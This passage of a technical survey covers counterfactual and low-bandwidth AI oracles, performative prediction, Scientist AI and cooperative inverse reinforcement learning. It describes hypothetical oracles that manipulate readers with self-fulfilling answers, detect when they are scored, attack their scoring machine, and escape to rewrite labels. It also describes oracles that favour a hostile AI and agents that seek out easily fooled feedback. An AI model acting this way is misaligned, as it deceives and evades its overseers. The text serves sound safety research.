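The design is a case of Armstrong's indifference methods, with a constant reward of zero whenever somebody reads the answer. It works only if the oracle can't affect the chance of that happening, so the random device that decides whether to erase the answer must be out of its reach. A score of $-(a-Y)^2$ is never above zero, so an oracle that could block erasures would block them all to get the zero reward. If the designers added a large enough constant to make every score positive, the oracle would have an incentive to cause erasures instead.

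The oracle must also aim to do well only on the present question. *Contest* (2019), in which Armstrong later offered prizes for good questions, required oracles to be *episodic*, meaning that each runs for one episode, gets its reward by the end of it, answers no further questions in the meantime and aims only to do well in that episode. An oracle that also aimed for reward in later episodes could use an answer that people read to make next year's economy calmer and easier to predict, which would improve its scores on later answers that get erased.

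*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* presents the same procedure as a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer, so it affects the world, but they set the reward to zero whether or not the answer turns out to be right. On tails, the reward depends on the world, but nobody ever reads the answer, so it doesn't affect the world. The diagram for each case therefore lacks the complete path from answer to world to reward that an incentive to influence the world would need.

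### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. The network predicts each company's profit, and a prediction that people read changes the profit. If a company would earn $u$ undisturbed and people read a prediction of $p$, it earns

$$0.7u + 0.6p.$$

If a company's undisturbed profit is 6, it earns 6 in an erasure event, so the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the prediction is 1.8 too low. A prediction $p$ that stayed accurate after people read it would have to satisfy $p = 4.2 + 0.6p$, which gives $p = 10.5$.

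More training doesn't close this gap. It can bring the error on erased answers towards zero, so the oracle's answer approaches $u$. But once people read $u$, the company earns $1.3u$, so the error on read answers approaches $0.3u$. Training doesn't correct this error because the oracle is scored only on answers nobody reads. Anyone who consults the oracle has to understand that "6" is the company's predicted profit if nobody sees the forecast.

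How much this matters depends on why people ask. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false. If it forecasts a famine, they hope to prevent it, so the useful forecast is one that assumes nobody was warned. The investor who reads "6" instead wants to know what the company will earn now that she and others have read the forecast.

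Heitzig presses this objection. Once people have asked a question and read the answer, the premise that they never learn the answer is false, so where the outcome depends on what they believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would let the oracle keep its influence but have it report a set of values, so that it can't choose between self-confirming answers. The oracle must report the smallest set that contains exactly the values that could come about if readers narrowed the set down in any way they liked and acted on the result. For simple questions about probabilities, under a mild assumption about how readers react, this set is the range from what would happen without an answer to the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company, repeated asking would give 6, then 7.8, then 8.88, and so on towards 10.5. If investors reacted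 to ranges as regularly as they do to single numbers, the oracle would report everything from 6 to 10.5. This range shows what the forecast may do, but it is much vaguer than either number.

### Asking an oracle about values

A program can check a company's profit but not whether a law is good, so to ask a counterfactual oracle about values, people have to ask about a judgement that somebody will record. For example, they could ask what average rating, from 0 to 10, a panel of a hundred citizens will give the law after three months of hearing evidence and arguing.

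When an answer is erased, the panel must meet, deliberate for the full three months and record its ratings without having seen the prediction. Otherwise, people can read the prediction and the panel doesn't need to meet. If one answer in fifty is erased, they would get about fifty predictions for each panel they convene. This works only if they do convene the panel after an erasure, because an oracle that expects them to cancel it will predict whatever gets recorded when no panel meets.

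Unlike the world in which people never turned an agent on, the hypothetical world in this arrangement sometimes happens, so it provides real evidence of what people conclude without the oracle's influence. The oracle still predicts the panel's actual verdict, including any prejudice or mistake the members would not have overcome in three months.

An entry in Armstrong's 2019 competition used a real body of this kind, the assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens that Ireland set up in 2016. The assembly heard experts and members of the public on abortion and other issues, then voted. The entrant would have asked an oracle in 2015 to predict the votes, with a penalty for each one it got wrong. The entrant expected only a fair stand-in for what a wise person would do, not superhuman wisdom, and thought the method better suited to testing an oracle's grasp of human morality than to making law.

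Another entrant, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament, wrote about the wording of questions. One tournament question asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They did, so forecasters who had bet against a lasting peace lost points, even though the treaty broke down two days later. An exact question can therefore get a correct but useless answer. If the question is loose, such as whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's own sense of the word, the answer becomes a forecast of what people will later think the word means. That may be what the asker wants to know when the question is about values.

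Some questions, such as how useful a person will find the answer, depend on that person reading it. For these, Armstrong suggested isolating the first reader and making the oracle act as if that reader would never be able to communicate with anyone else. This removes the oracle's motive to manipulate other people through the reader, but it doesn't protect the reader from manipulation.

The competition offered 1,000 dollars for questions that were both safe and useful. In the announcement's example, people have a million possible AI safety projects to fund and can't tell which would do best. They commit to picking two teams at random if the oracle's answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. If the oracle can earn a score only when its chosen team is one of the two, it will almost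 never earn one, and even then it learns what people think after a year, not which project was in fact better.

Most of the strong entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. The researcher Wei Dai proposed that it predict the best posts on an AI safety forum in some future period. A program would score each prediction by its similarity to the posts readers rated highest. A broader version covered future articles in any newspaper or journal. Wei Dai also proposed that the oracle predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, which might include asking the oracle more questions. Another entrant suggested that people wait a week after each erasure and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle would have to predict that message.

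Wei Dai noted that an oracle forecasting future news has no reason to predict a disaster that would destroy its scoring equipment, because it gets a score only if that equipment survives until the scoring date. People who read a reassuring forecast might feel safer than they should.

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won $350 for several counterfactual questions, any one of which would have earned the prize, because they were the most useful of those that used an oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work. Wei Dai and William_S shared a second $350 prize, for a different kind of oracle. The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to the person who proposed the message idea, for pointing out a flaw in it. If several oracles predict overlapping periods, a harmful message could pass from one to the next.

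### Other ways to leave the reader out

The original design relies on a reward. Paul Christiano asked whether it needed one, and Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it did not. The alternative is a system that sees a series of observations and predicts the next one. On some occasions its prediction is hidden from everyone, and a special message $e$, for "erasure", then appears in its record. Let $h$ be the record so far, $p$ the prediction and $o$ the next observation. The system always gives the best prediction of $o$ given $h$ *followed by* $e$, whether or not an erasure is really about to happen. If no information leaks out during erasures, then

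$$P(o \mid h, e, p) = P(o \mid h, e, p')$$

for any two predictions $p$ and $p'$, so the prediction can't affect what it predicts.

People can also roughly measure such a predictor's influence by comparing its predictions with and without the message $e$. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, it predicts 6 with the message and 10.5 without it, so forecasting could move the result by roughly 4.5. If the two predictions are the same, there is less to worry about.

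Armstrong extends the idea to agents that act. The designers name a variable $b$ through which the agent should not pursue its goal, such as what it learns about its reward, and a default action $\hat a$. The agent then picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\beta} P(b = \beta \mid \hat a, h)\; \mathbb{E}\big[S \mid b = \beta, a, h\big],$$

where $S$ is now the agent's score. It considers the real consequences of $a$, except that it gives $b$ the probabilities that $b$ would have had under the default action. Let $b$ be the owner's answer to the household robot, and let the neutral question be the default. The robot then values the leading question at 5.5, the same as the neutral one, and no longer gains by leading its owner. Armstrong describes this as essentially the same construction as counterfactual reward learning, with people reading the prediction as the banned route in the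 oracle's case.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on systems trained to predict text and other data, uses the same device without any reward. It proposes that people set up a true random number generator, agree that a certain number means "ignore the predictor's output", and ask for a prediction given that this number comes up. Even a deceptive system could not influence the number. The passage acknowledges that the details of the set-up may still leave an incentive to manipulate the world.

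Everitt and colleagues represent the oracle with a twin diagram. People read the answer in the actual world, but nobody reads it in the hypothetical one, where the reward is computed. No arrow runs from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that state. The diagram makes the incentive easy to see but doesn't show how to obtain a reward from a world that never happens, so Everitt and colleagues refer to the coin toss procedure for that.

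Holtman moves the erasure into the oracle's planning. The system has a learning world, in which it gathers data about real events, and a planning world, which is a model it uses to choose its actions. It can act only by displaying text on a screen. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever text the oracle chooses, and the oracle picks the text that best predicts what happens there. It then displays that text in the real world. No real answer has to be withheld, because the erasures happen only in the model.

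This design makes learning harder, because the oracle must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without any records of them doing so. Holtman observes that Armstrong and O'Rorke's random erasures solve this problem, since they are a kind of exploration that produces the missing data. A cleverer learning system might not need erasures if it could use earlier occasions when people saw an answer to a different question. If that answer revealed nothing about the present question, those people were as uninformed about it as people looking at a blank screen. This approach seems reasonable for predicting company profits, but it would be much harder for predicting a panel's verdict. If no answer is ever erased, the panel may never meet, and the oracle has to infer its verdicts from other evidence.

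### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose its answer from a short list. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards, so it still has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. The only protection is that the short list leaves it little room to manipulate anyone.

In exchange, it can answer questions that depend on people using the answer. In William_S's winning entry, people give such an oracle a plan for building a safe AI system and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one line and people pick another at random. They spend equal time thinking about each, and the oracle is rewarded if they judge its choice more useful. In Wei Dai's winning entry, people ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation.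 The oracle can name only a location and a type of place to look, such as a basement. The police search there, and the reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover.

Armstrong compared the designs in a simulation in which an oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5 and its prediction affects the result. The predictions −2 and 4 are self-confirming on average. The oracle can also get a perfect score by predicting a number very close to 2.5, which counts as cheating and represents tricking its users or hacking the equipment. An oracle that could choose from 101 values spaced 0.1 apart tried them all, found 2.5 and gave that answer from then on.

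A low-bandwidth oracle could choose only from the 11 whole numbers, so it never found the cheat. It settled on −2 in about half of 1,000 runs and on −3 in the rest. Both predictions had an average squared error of 1. After a prediction of −2, the result varies at random around an average of −2. After −3, the result is always −4, so the prediction is always off by 1. The oracle therefore has no incentive to prefer an unpredictable result that it gets right on average over a predictable one that it gets slightly wrong.

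In the same simulation, one in ten of the counterfactual oracle's answers was erased, and the world received a 0 instead. The oracle soon settled on 1, the average result after a 0, rather than 2.5. By the simulation's formula, the average result after people read "1" is 2, so the oracle's read answers had the same kind of error as in the company example.

The short list worked in this simulation because it left out 2.5, which the oracle would have chosen. People who write a real list have to recognise the dangerous entries themselves, which they can do only if the list is short and they understand every item on it.

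An answer chosen from a short list also conveys little information. Choosing from 32 possibilities gives 5 bits, so a 10-bit answer takes two questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider asking a separate oracle for each half. This adds no new danger if people can check the first half before they ask for the second, but otherwise each oracle may supply half of a harmful message. The design therefore best suits questions that people can divide into small parts and verify one part at a time.

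Choosing from a harmless-looking list can still matter a great deal. In another of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle picked the best of several courses of action that people had drawn up, and judges scored the consequences later. In the discussion under *Contest*, the entrant who had found the flaw in the message idea described a case where a hostile AI system is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile system would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle will recommend a different action.

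## Training counterfactual oracles and how they can fail, 2019 to 2026

Armstrong and O'Rorke's argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes a system that already maximises its expected score, but a real oracle would have to learn to predict. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that it would do so through supervised learning, in which a program compares a system's output with a correct answer, called the label, and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. The oracle differs only in that it never stops learning and a random draw picks its training examples. An erasure event is the selection of a question for training.

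The label for a selected question must come from people or events that the answer has not influenced, though people may see the question. The program then measures the distance between the answer and the label and updates the oracle. It does not update the oracle on answers that people read.

Paul Christiano had already described this arrangement for systems that imitate human judgement, calling it *counterfactual oversight*. In his post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he explains that the usual routine of collecting labelled data, training a system and then deploying it can fail because the world changes and the data become less relevant, or because accidental patterns in the data don't hold elsewhere. He proposes labelling a random subset of the questions the system meets in use, chosen only after it has answered them. He considers this excessive for most purposes and would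 be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. He values it mainly as a check on whether supervised learning could still work for very powerful systems.

### What random selection guarantees

Let $x$ be a question, $a$ the oracle's answer and $E$ the event that the draw selects the question. If nothing about the question or the answer helps to predict the draw, then $P(E \mid x, a) = P(E)$, and by Bayes' rule

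$$P(x, a \mid E) = P(x, a \mid \neg E).$$

The scored answers are therefore a fair sample of all the answers. An oracle that does well on them must answer the other questions equally well, judged by what would have happened if nobody had read those answers. Accuracy is not guaranteed once people read them, which is why the company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

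A fair sample can also miss rare disasters. Suppose the draw selects 1% of questions for scoring, so that 1,000 scored answers take 100,000 questions, and suppose the oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. People will then read about ten disastrous answers, but there is a $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, chance that none of the 1,000 scored answers is disastrous. A perfect record on 1,000 scored answers is weak evidence, because an oracle that fails on three questions in a thousand would still have about a one in twenty chance of achieving it. By then, people would have read some 300 of its failures.

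The guarantee fails completely if the oracle can detect when it is being scored. Training then does not shape the answers it gives when it detects that people will read them, because no update follows. It is easy to reveal this by accident. For example, if officials exempt urgent questions from erasure, a question's urgency reveals that nobody will score the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

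### The cost of rare erasures

At 100 questions a day and a 1% erasure rate, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes nearly three years. This delay matters most when the world changes. Collecting ten examples of the new conditions takes about 1,000 questions, and in the meantime people read about 990 answers from an out-of-date oracle. Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly harmfully, while it adjusts.

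A higher erasure rate speeds up learning but withholds more answers. Designers could erase every answer at first, so that every question yields a scored answer, and lower the rate once the oracle predicts well. Christiano expects that a sophisticated system could learn mostly from unlabelled examples and would need only about as much data as a system that used no labels.

Rare erasures also make the world that the oracle predicts unusual. Suppose an oracle forecasts every morning how many cars will be trapped by river flooding, and a city's officials read the forecast. On the one morning in a hundred when the forecast is erased, they close the riverside roads as a precaution. The oracle learns that hardly any cars get trapped after an erasure, so it forecasts almost none, even before a flood. Officials read this on the other 99 mornings and leave the roads open. The forecast is correct for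 mornings with an erasure, but few cars are trapped on those mornings because officials respond to the erasure by closing the roads.

Christiano's warning about conditioning on extremely improbable events applies less here. With a recorded chance of 1% instead of one in a billion, the earlier calculation gives a probability of about 0.005% that the records are wrong. An erasure rate of 1% is high enough to avoid strange hypotheses without making erasures routine for the people who depend on the answers.

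### Harmful answers by accident

An untrained oracle gives almost random answers, and at a 1% erasure rate people read 99 out of 100 of them. One of these answers might by chance be dangerously persuasive. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads that answer does not help, because the answer can still persuade its reader.

The usual reply is that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards such messages, and that random text is extremely unlikely to contain one. There are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters over an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and almost all of them are gibberish. The reply is weaker for an oracle that has already learnt from human writing, because its early mistakes would be fluent, and for one that picks from a short list, where a dangerous entry may come up one time in 32. Erasing everything at first deals with both cases, at least until the oracle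 meets new kinds of questions.

Dai lists other ways in which a well-trained oracle might give harmful answers. Like the low-bandwidth oracle described earlier, it may favour a hostile system that will one day control its scoring. It may conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change its labels at some point, and answer to suit them. An oracle that cannot predict people exactly may predict a human-like agent whose values are not human. For these reasons, Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) did in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

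### Goals that reach across episodes

An oracle that is rewarded for its later scores can have a strong incentive to calm the economy with a misleading answer, even when erasures are rare. Suppose the misleading answer loses 1 point if it is erased, which happens 1% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01 points. If people read it, each later scored answer gains 0.1 points. The next 1,000 questions will include about ten scored answers, for a total gain of 1 point. Since people read the misleading answer 99% of the time, the expected gain is 0.99 points, or 99 times the expected loss.

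In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter described a training procedure that would produce such an oracle. After each episode, the procedure keeps the system if it succeeded and replaces it with a random one if it failed. Over a long enough run, the surviving system will be one that succeeds in every later episode, and systems that use their answers to make later episodes easier have an advantage. The commenter at first thought the argument covered common training methods, but withdrew this for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps. Dai had pointed out that each step reduces the loss on a single episode, and so should lead away from any system that sacrifices its present score for later ones. The commenter still thought the argument might apply to evolutionary methods, which select whole systems.

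Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that far-sighted systems might arise anyway because they are simpler or more natural. An agent trained to plan over many steps within an episode may keep planning past the episode's end if its actions still have effects there. Dai thought this less likely for an oracle that gives one answer per episode. If some part of the network controlled how far ahead it looked, gradient descent should keep reducing that distance to zero. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to at least roughly converge to optimising the reward of each episode. His claim is about what the training procedure optimises, whereas Hubinger worried that the trained system may optimise something else. Dai concluded that this can happen in so many ways that researchers should probably look for a general solution.

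A comment on *Oracle paper* describes a danger that remains even if an oracle cares only about its present reward. Many similar oracles may exist, and they are likely to reason alike. Let $K^*$ be the event that some other oracle has already given a harmful answer, and $O(K)$ the event that this oracle gives one. If

$$P(K^* \mid O(K)) > P(K^*),$$

then giving a harmful answer makes it more probable, from the oracle's point of view, that another oracle did so earlier, escaped human control and will free this one before it shuts down. The oracle's answer doesn't cause any of this. An oracle that considered only the causal effects of its answers would ignore the correlation, but designers would have to make sure that training produced an oracle of that kind.

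### An insecure scoring system

Dai originally argued that the oracle cannot cheat if an erased answer is read only by a secure program that computes a distance. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable oracle might be able to influence. Making the machine hard to attack would be a form of containment, and people would still be running a system that was looking for ways around it.

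Christiano replied that gradient descent would not train an oracle to attack the machine, so the question is again what the trained system is aiming at. Dai then compared two systems that training might produce. One minimises the true distance between its answer and the label, and the other minimises the number that the machine computes. They behave identically as long as neither has tampered with the machine, so no one can tell them apart by their scores.

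Dai soon noticed that even a system that minimises the true distance is not safe enough, because it could escape and change the label to match its answer. People need a system that minimises the distance as though it could not influence the label, even when it can. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and became less confident that training would find one.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* attributes the difficulty to the training data. If no training example contains a prediction that affected its own outcome, the data do not determine whether the oracle will take such effects into account when they become possible. Erasure keeps the oracle's influence out of the labels, so it provides no examples that would penalise the oracle for exploiting that influence.

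### Oracles that learn from one another

Erasing one oracle's answer does not help if people read the same forecast from another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first may anticipate this. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the erasures of two oracles' answers to a question about $Y$. The first oracle does best to report

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E_1] = P(E_2 \mid E_1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E_1, E_2] + P(\neg E_2 \mid E_1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E_1, \neg E_2].$$

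People wanted $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E_1, E_2]$, the expected outcome if they read neither answer. If erasures are rare and independent, most of the weight falls on the last term, in which people have read the other oracle's answer.

The company from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows how much this can matter. It earns 6 undisturbed and $4.2 + 0.6p$ after people read a forecast of $p$. Suppose two investment firms each train an oracle on the company, with independent erasures at a rate of 1%, and both oracles settle on the same answer $a$. When one answer is erased, people still read the other 99% of the time, so

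$$a = 0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times (4.2 + 0.6a),$$

which gives $a \approx 10.39$. This is close to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid. Neither oracle influences its own labels, but each learns from a world that the other has influenced. If both start at 6, they move to about 7.8, then 8.8, and on towards 10.39.

The remedy is a shared erasure event, in which one random draw hides every oracle's answer at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the reward for a single oracle that answers $m$ questions together:

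$$R = I_E\big(S(Y_1, a_1) + S(Y_2, a_2) + \dots + S(Y_m, a_m)\big),$$

with $I_E$ and $S$ as in the original design. If several oracles use the same event $E$, each predicts what happens when people read none of the answers, and both firms' oracles return to 6. Scoring only when independent draws happen to coincide would achieve the same, but two 1% draws coincide once in 10,000 questions, so 1,000 scored answers would take ten million.

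A shared event would require competing firms to accept the same draw and withhold their forecasts on the same occasions. A single firm that kept publishing would contaminate everyone else's labels. The erasure world would also become stranger as more people used the oracles, since a whole market would lose its forecasts at once.

### Scoring predictions that change events

Economists and computer scientists study the same problem without erasures, often under the name *performative prediction*. In one version, a prediction affects events only by informing somebody's decision. Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an expert paid for accuracy then gains by steering the decision-maker towards options whose results are easy to predict.

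Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.05, and the expert's penalty is the squared error of the forecast for the chosen option. An honest expert leads the decision-maker to choose A and receives an average penalty of 0.24. An expert who is honest about B but claims that A has only a 0.04 chance leads the decision-maker to choose B. The false forecast for A is then never scored, and the average penalty falls to 0.0475.

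A decision market, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option, has the same weakness if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. One fix is to randomise, taking the favoured option with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, and then to divide the penalty by the probability of the option taken. These probabilities cancel in the expected penalty, so errors about both options count in full. The expected penalty is now $0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875$ for honesty and about 0.60 for the lie. As with erasure, getting honest predictions requires an occasional sacrifice, here taking an option that looks worse.

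Hudson shows that competition between experts can remove the need to randomise. Several experts make predictions, and each gains only what the others lose. An option with unpredictable results then lowers all their scores equally, so no expert gains by steering the decision-maker away from it.

In the more general case, the prediction itself changes the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let $f(p)$ be the predictor's probabilities after it announces $p$. An honest prediction is a *fixed point*, where $f(p) = p$. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, one that allows no ties for the best report, sometimes rewards a dishonest report more than an honest one. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the effect of the announcement. If $f$ is a random smooth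 function, then under mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

They also prove a limit on the error. For a best-scoring report $p$,

$$\lVert p - f(p) \rVert \le \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the report and the truth after the announcement. $L_f$ is the most that $f$ can change per unit of change in the report. $L_G$ and $\gamma$ depend on the scoring rule through $G(p)$, the expected score of an honest predictor with belief $p$. $L_G$ is an upper bound on the steepness of $G$, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on its curvature.

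For a single event and the squared penalty, a more exact form of the theorem gives $|p - f(p)| \le |f'(p)| \times |1 - 2p|/2$. Suppose announcing a probability $p$ of a strike makes the true probability $0.3 + 0.25p$. The honest report is 0.4. The expected penalty, however, is

$$0.5p^2 - 0.35p + 0.3,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.35$. After that announcement the strike has a probability of 0.3875, so the report is wrong by 0.0375, exactly the limit of $0.25 \times 0.3/2$. The predictor accepts a small error because the lower forecast makes the strike less likely and its outcome easier to predict. In an erasure event, the announcement has no effect, so $f'(p) = 0$ and the theorem leaves no room for error.

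In a more dramatic example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers' reactions make forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all self-confirming. Under the paper's function for these reactions, the average squared penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 but only 0.054 for a forecast of 1, after which a bank run occurs with probability 0.946. The system therefore scores best with an inaccurate forecast that makes a run very likely, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate.

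For events with two outcomes, designers can choose scoring rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like, provided they can limit the prediction's influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common. They also find that some learning procedures, such as repeatedly refitting the predictor to the data that followed its last prediction, end at or near fixed points. These procedures do not reward steering but can still produce a bad self-confirming forecast.

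### Scientist AI

Another way to keep predictions from influencing their own labels is to collect all the data before the predictor answers anything. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, *Scientist AI*, in 2025, and a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a formal argument for its safety. Its predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed dataset. A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to do with these estimates.

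Most text records what people say, including what they want. The design would therefore store a Flat Earth Society claim, for example, as "the Society stated this in 2025" and treat its truth as a separate, hidden variable. The predictor should then explain people's goals and deceptions as facts about those people instead of imitating them.

Training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no reward, update or choice between saved versions of the predictor may depend on what would happen if people used its predictions. The predictor can still forecast those effects. Later observations may be added to the dataset, but only for a new training run. Earlier predictions can still influence that run, because the new data will describe a world they helped to shape. This influence is slower than through a live feedback loop, and no run rewards a predictor for having shaped the world.

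Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the system tries to predict what will happen after people read the answer. Let $Q$ be the predictor and $\tilde{Q}$ the answer that the scaffold releases. For a statement $y$ in context $x$, the scaffold looks for a number $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big),$$

where "do" means that the predictor treats the release as an outside intervention. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. According to Heitzig, earlier papers in the programme had suggested asking only counterfactual questions. Heitzig offers the set-valued oracle as a way to avoid the choice between self-confirming answers, but notes that proper scoring rules are hard to devise for sets.

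Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence-invariance with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability from 1/4 to 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards a target, say 10, by announcing 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours steps to the right at 5 must equally favour steps to the left at −5. This prevents it from steering towards 10 from both sides, but it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how much symmetry the world has.

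Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same check for an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the deployment layer compares them with safety thresholds. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

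The main theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm despite this check. At any stage of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues group predictors by training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the share after training would be at most one in a thousand.

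The proof is a short averaging argument, so the theorem's value depends on the case for small factors. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the predictor must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The errors could well be related, since a single misunderstanding of how people become dependent on a chatbot might produce thousands of them.

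The 2026 paper specifies requirements for preparing the data but no finished algorithm, and it leaves several assumptions about language and learning to be tested on a concrete system. It proposes testing the theorem's premises by training many predictors from independent random starts, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the test could not prove that claim even if it found none, because neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

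## Causal diagrams and the interpretation of feedback, 2016 to 2022

Erasure events and fixed datasets prevent a predictor's answers from affecting the labels it learns from. Designers can't do the same for an assistant that works with a person, because what the person says and does depends on what the assistant does. They can instead let the assistant affect the feedback but have it treat that feedback as evidence about a goal it can't affect. How well this works depends on how the assistant interprets what people say.

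### A goal drawn before play begins

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled assistance as a game between a human and a robot. Before play begins, a starting state and a parameter $\theta$ are drawn at random. Only the human observes $\theta$, which determines what the human wants. At every step both players see the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and earn the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Since $\theta$ never changes during play, nothing the robot does can change its goal. The robot can only learn about $\theta$ by watching the human, and it has a reason to do so because its reward depends on $\theta$.

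The game was meant to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee, infers a reward function and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself. The game solves this by giving both players the human's reward. The second is that the usual method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for people acting to teach the robot.

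In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, the 92 staples they would make together are worth as much to her as 51 of each.

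A robot that expected her to ignore it would take one of each to mean that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The same action therefore supports different conclusions depending on whether she is teaching, which the robot cannot tell from the action alone. In simulations of a navigation task, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than efficient ones did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and it did best when it expected behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. When it expected random behaviour, it learnt nothing, and when it expected perfect behaviour, it could not tell apart the many reward functions that led to the same best route.

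*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve these games and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. The robot still needs some model of how the human's actions depend on $\theta$.

Many systems lack such a model. They use *reward modelling*, which means fitting a reward function to the feedback and optimising the result. In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues drew reward modelling and the cooperative game as causal influence diagrams. In reward modelling, an arrow runs from the person's preferences to the feedback and another from the feedback to the reward, so an agent can raise its reward by changing the feedback. In the cooperative game, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward. The robot never sees that reward,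 and may still not know how much it has received when the game ends.

### The expert and the fool

The 2019 version of Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering includes a small grid world for comparing such designs. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where each object counts as +1 if the user likes that kind of object and −1 if the user dislikes it. The agent doesn't know the user's tastes. It can ask an expert, who reports them correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. The agent's reward model treats either answer as correct.

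Suppose the user likes diamonds and dislikes rocks. One of each in the goal area is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ to the user. The same pair is worth 2 to an agent that has asked the fool, so the agent will usually do better by asking the fool and collecting everything.

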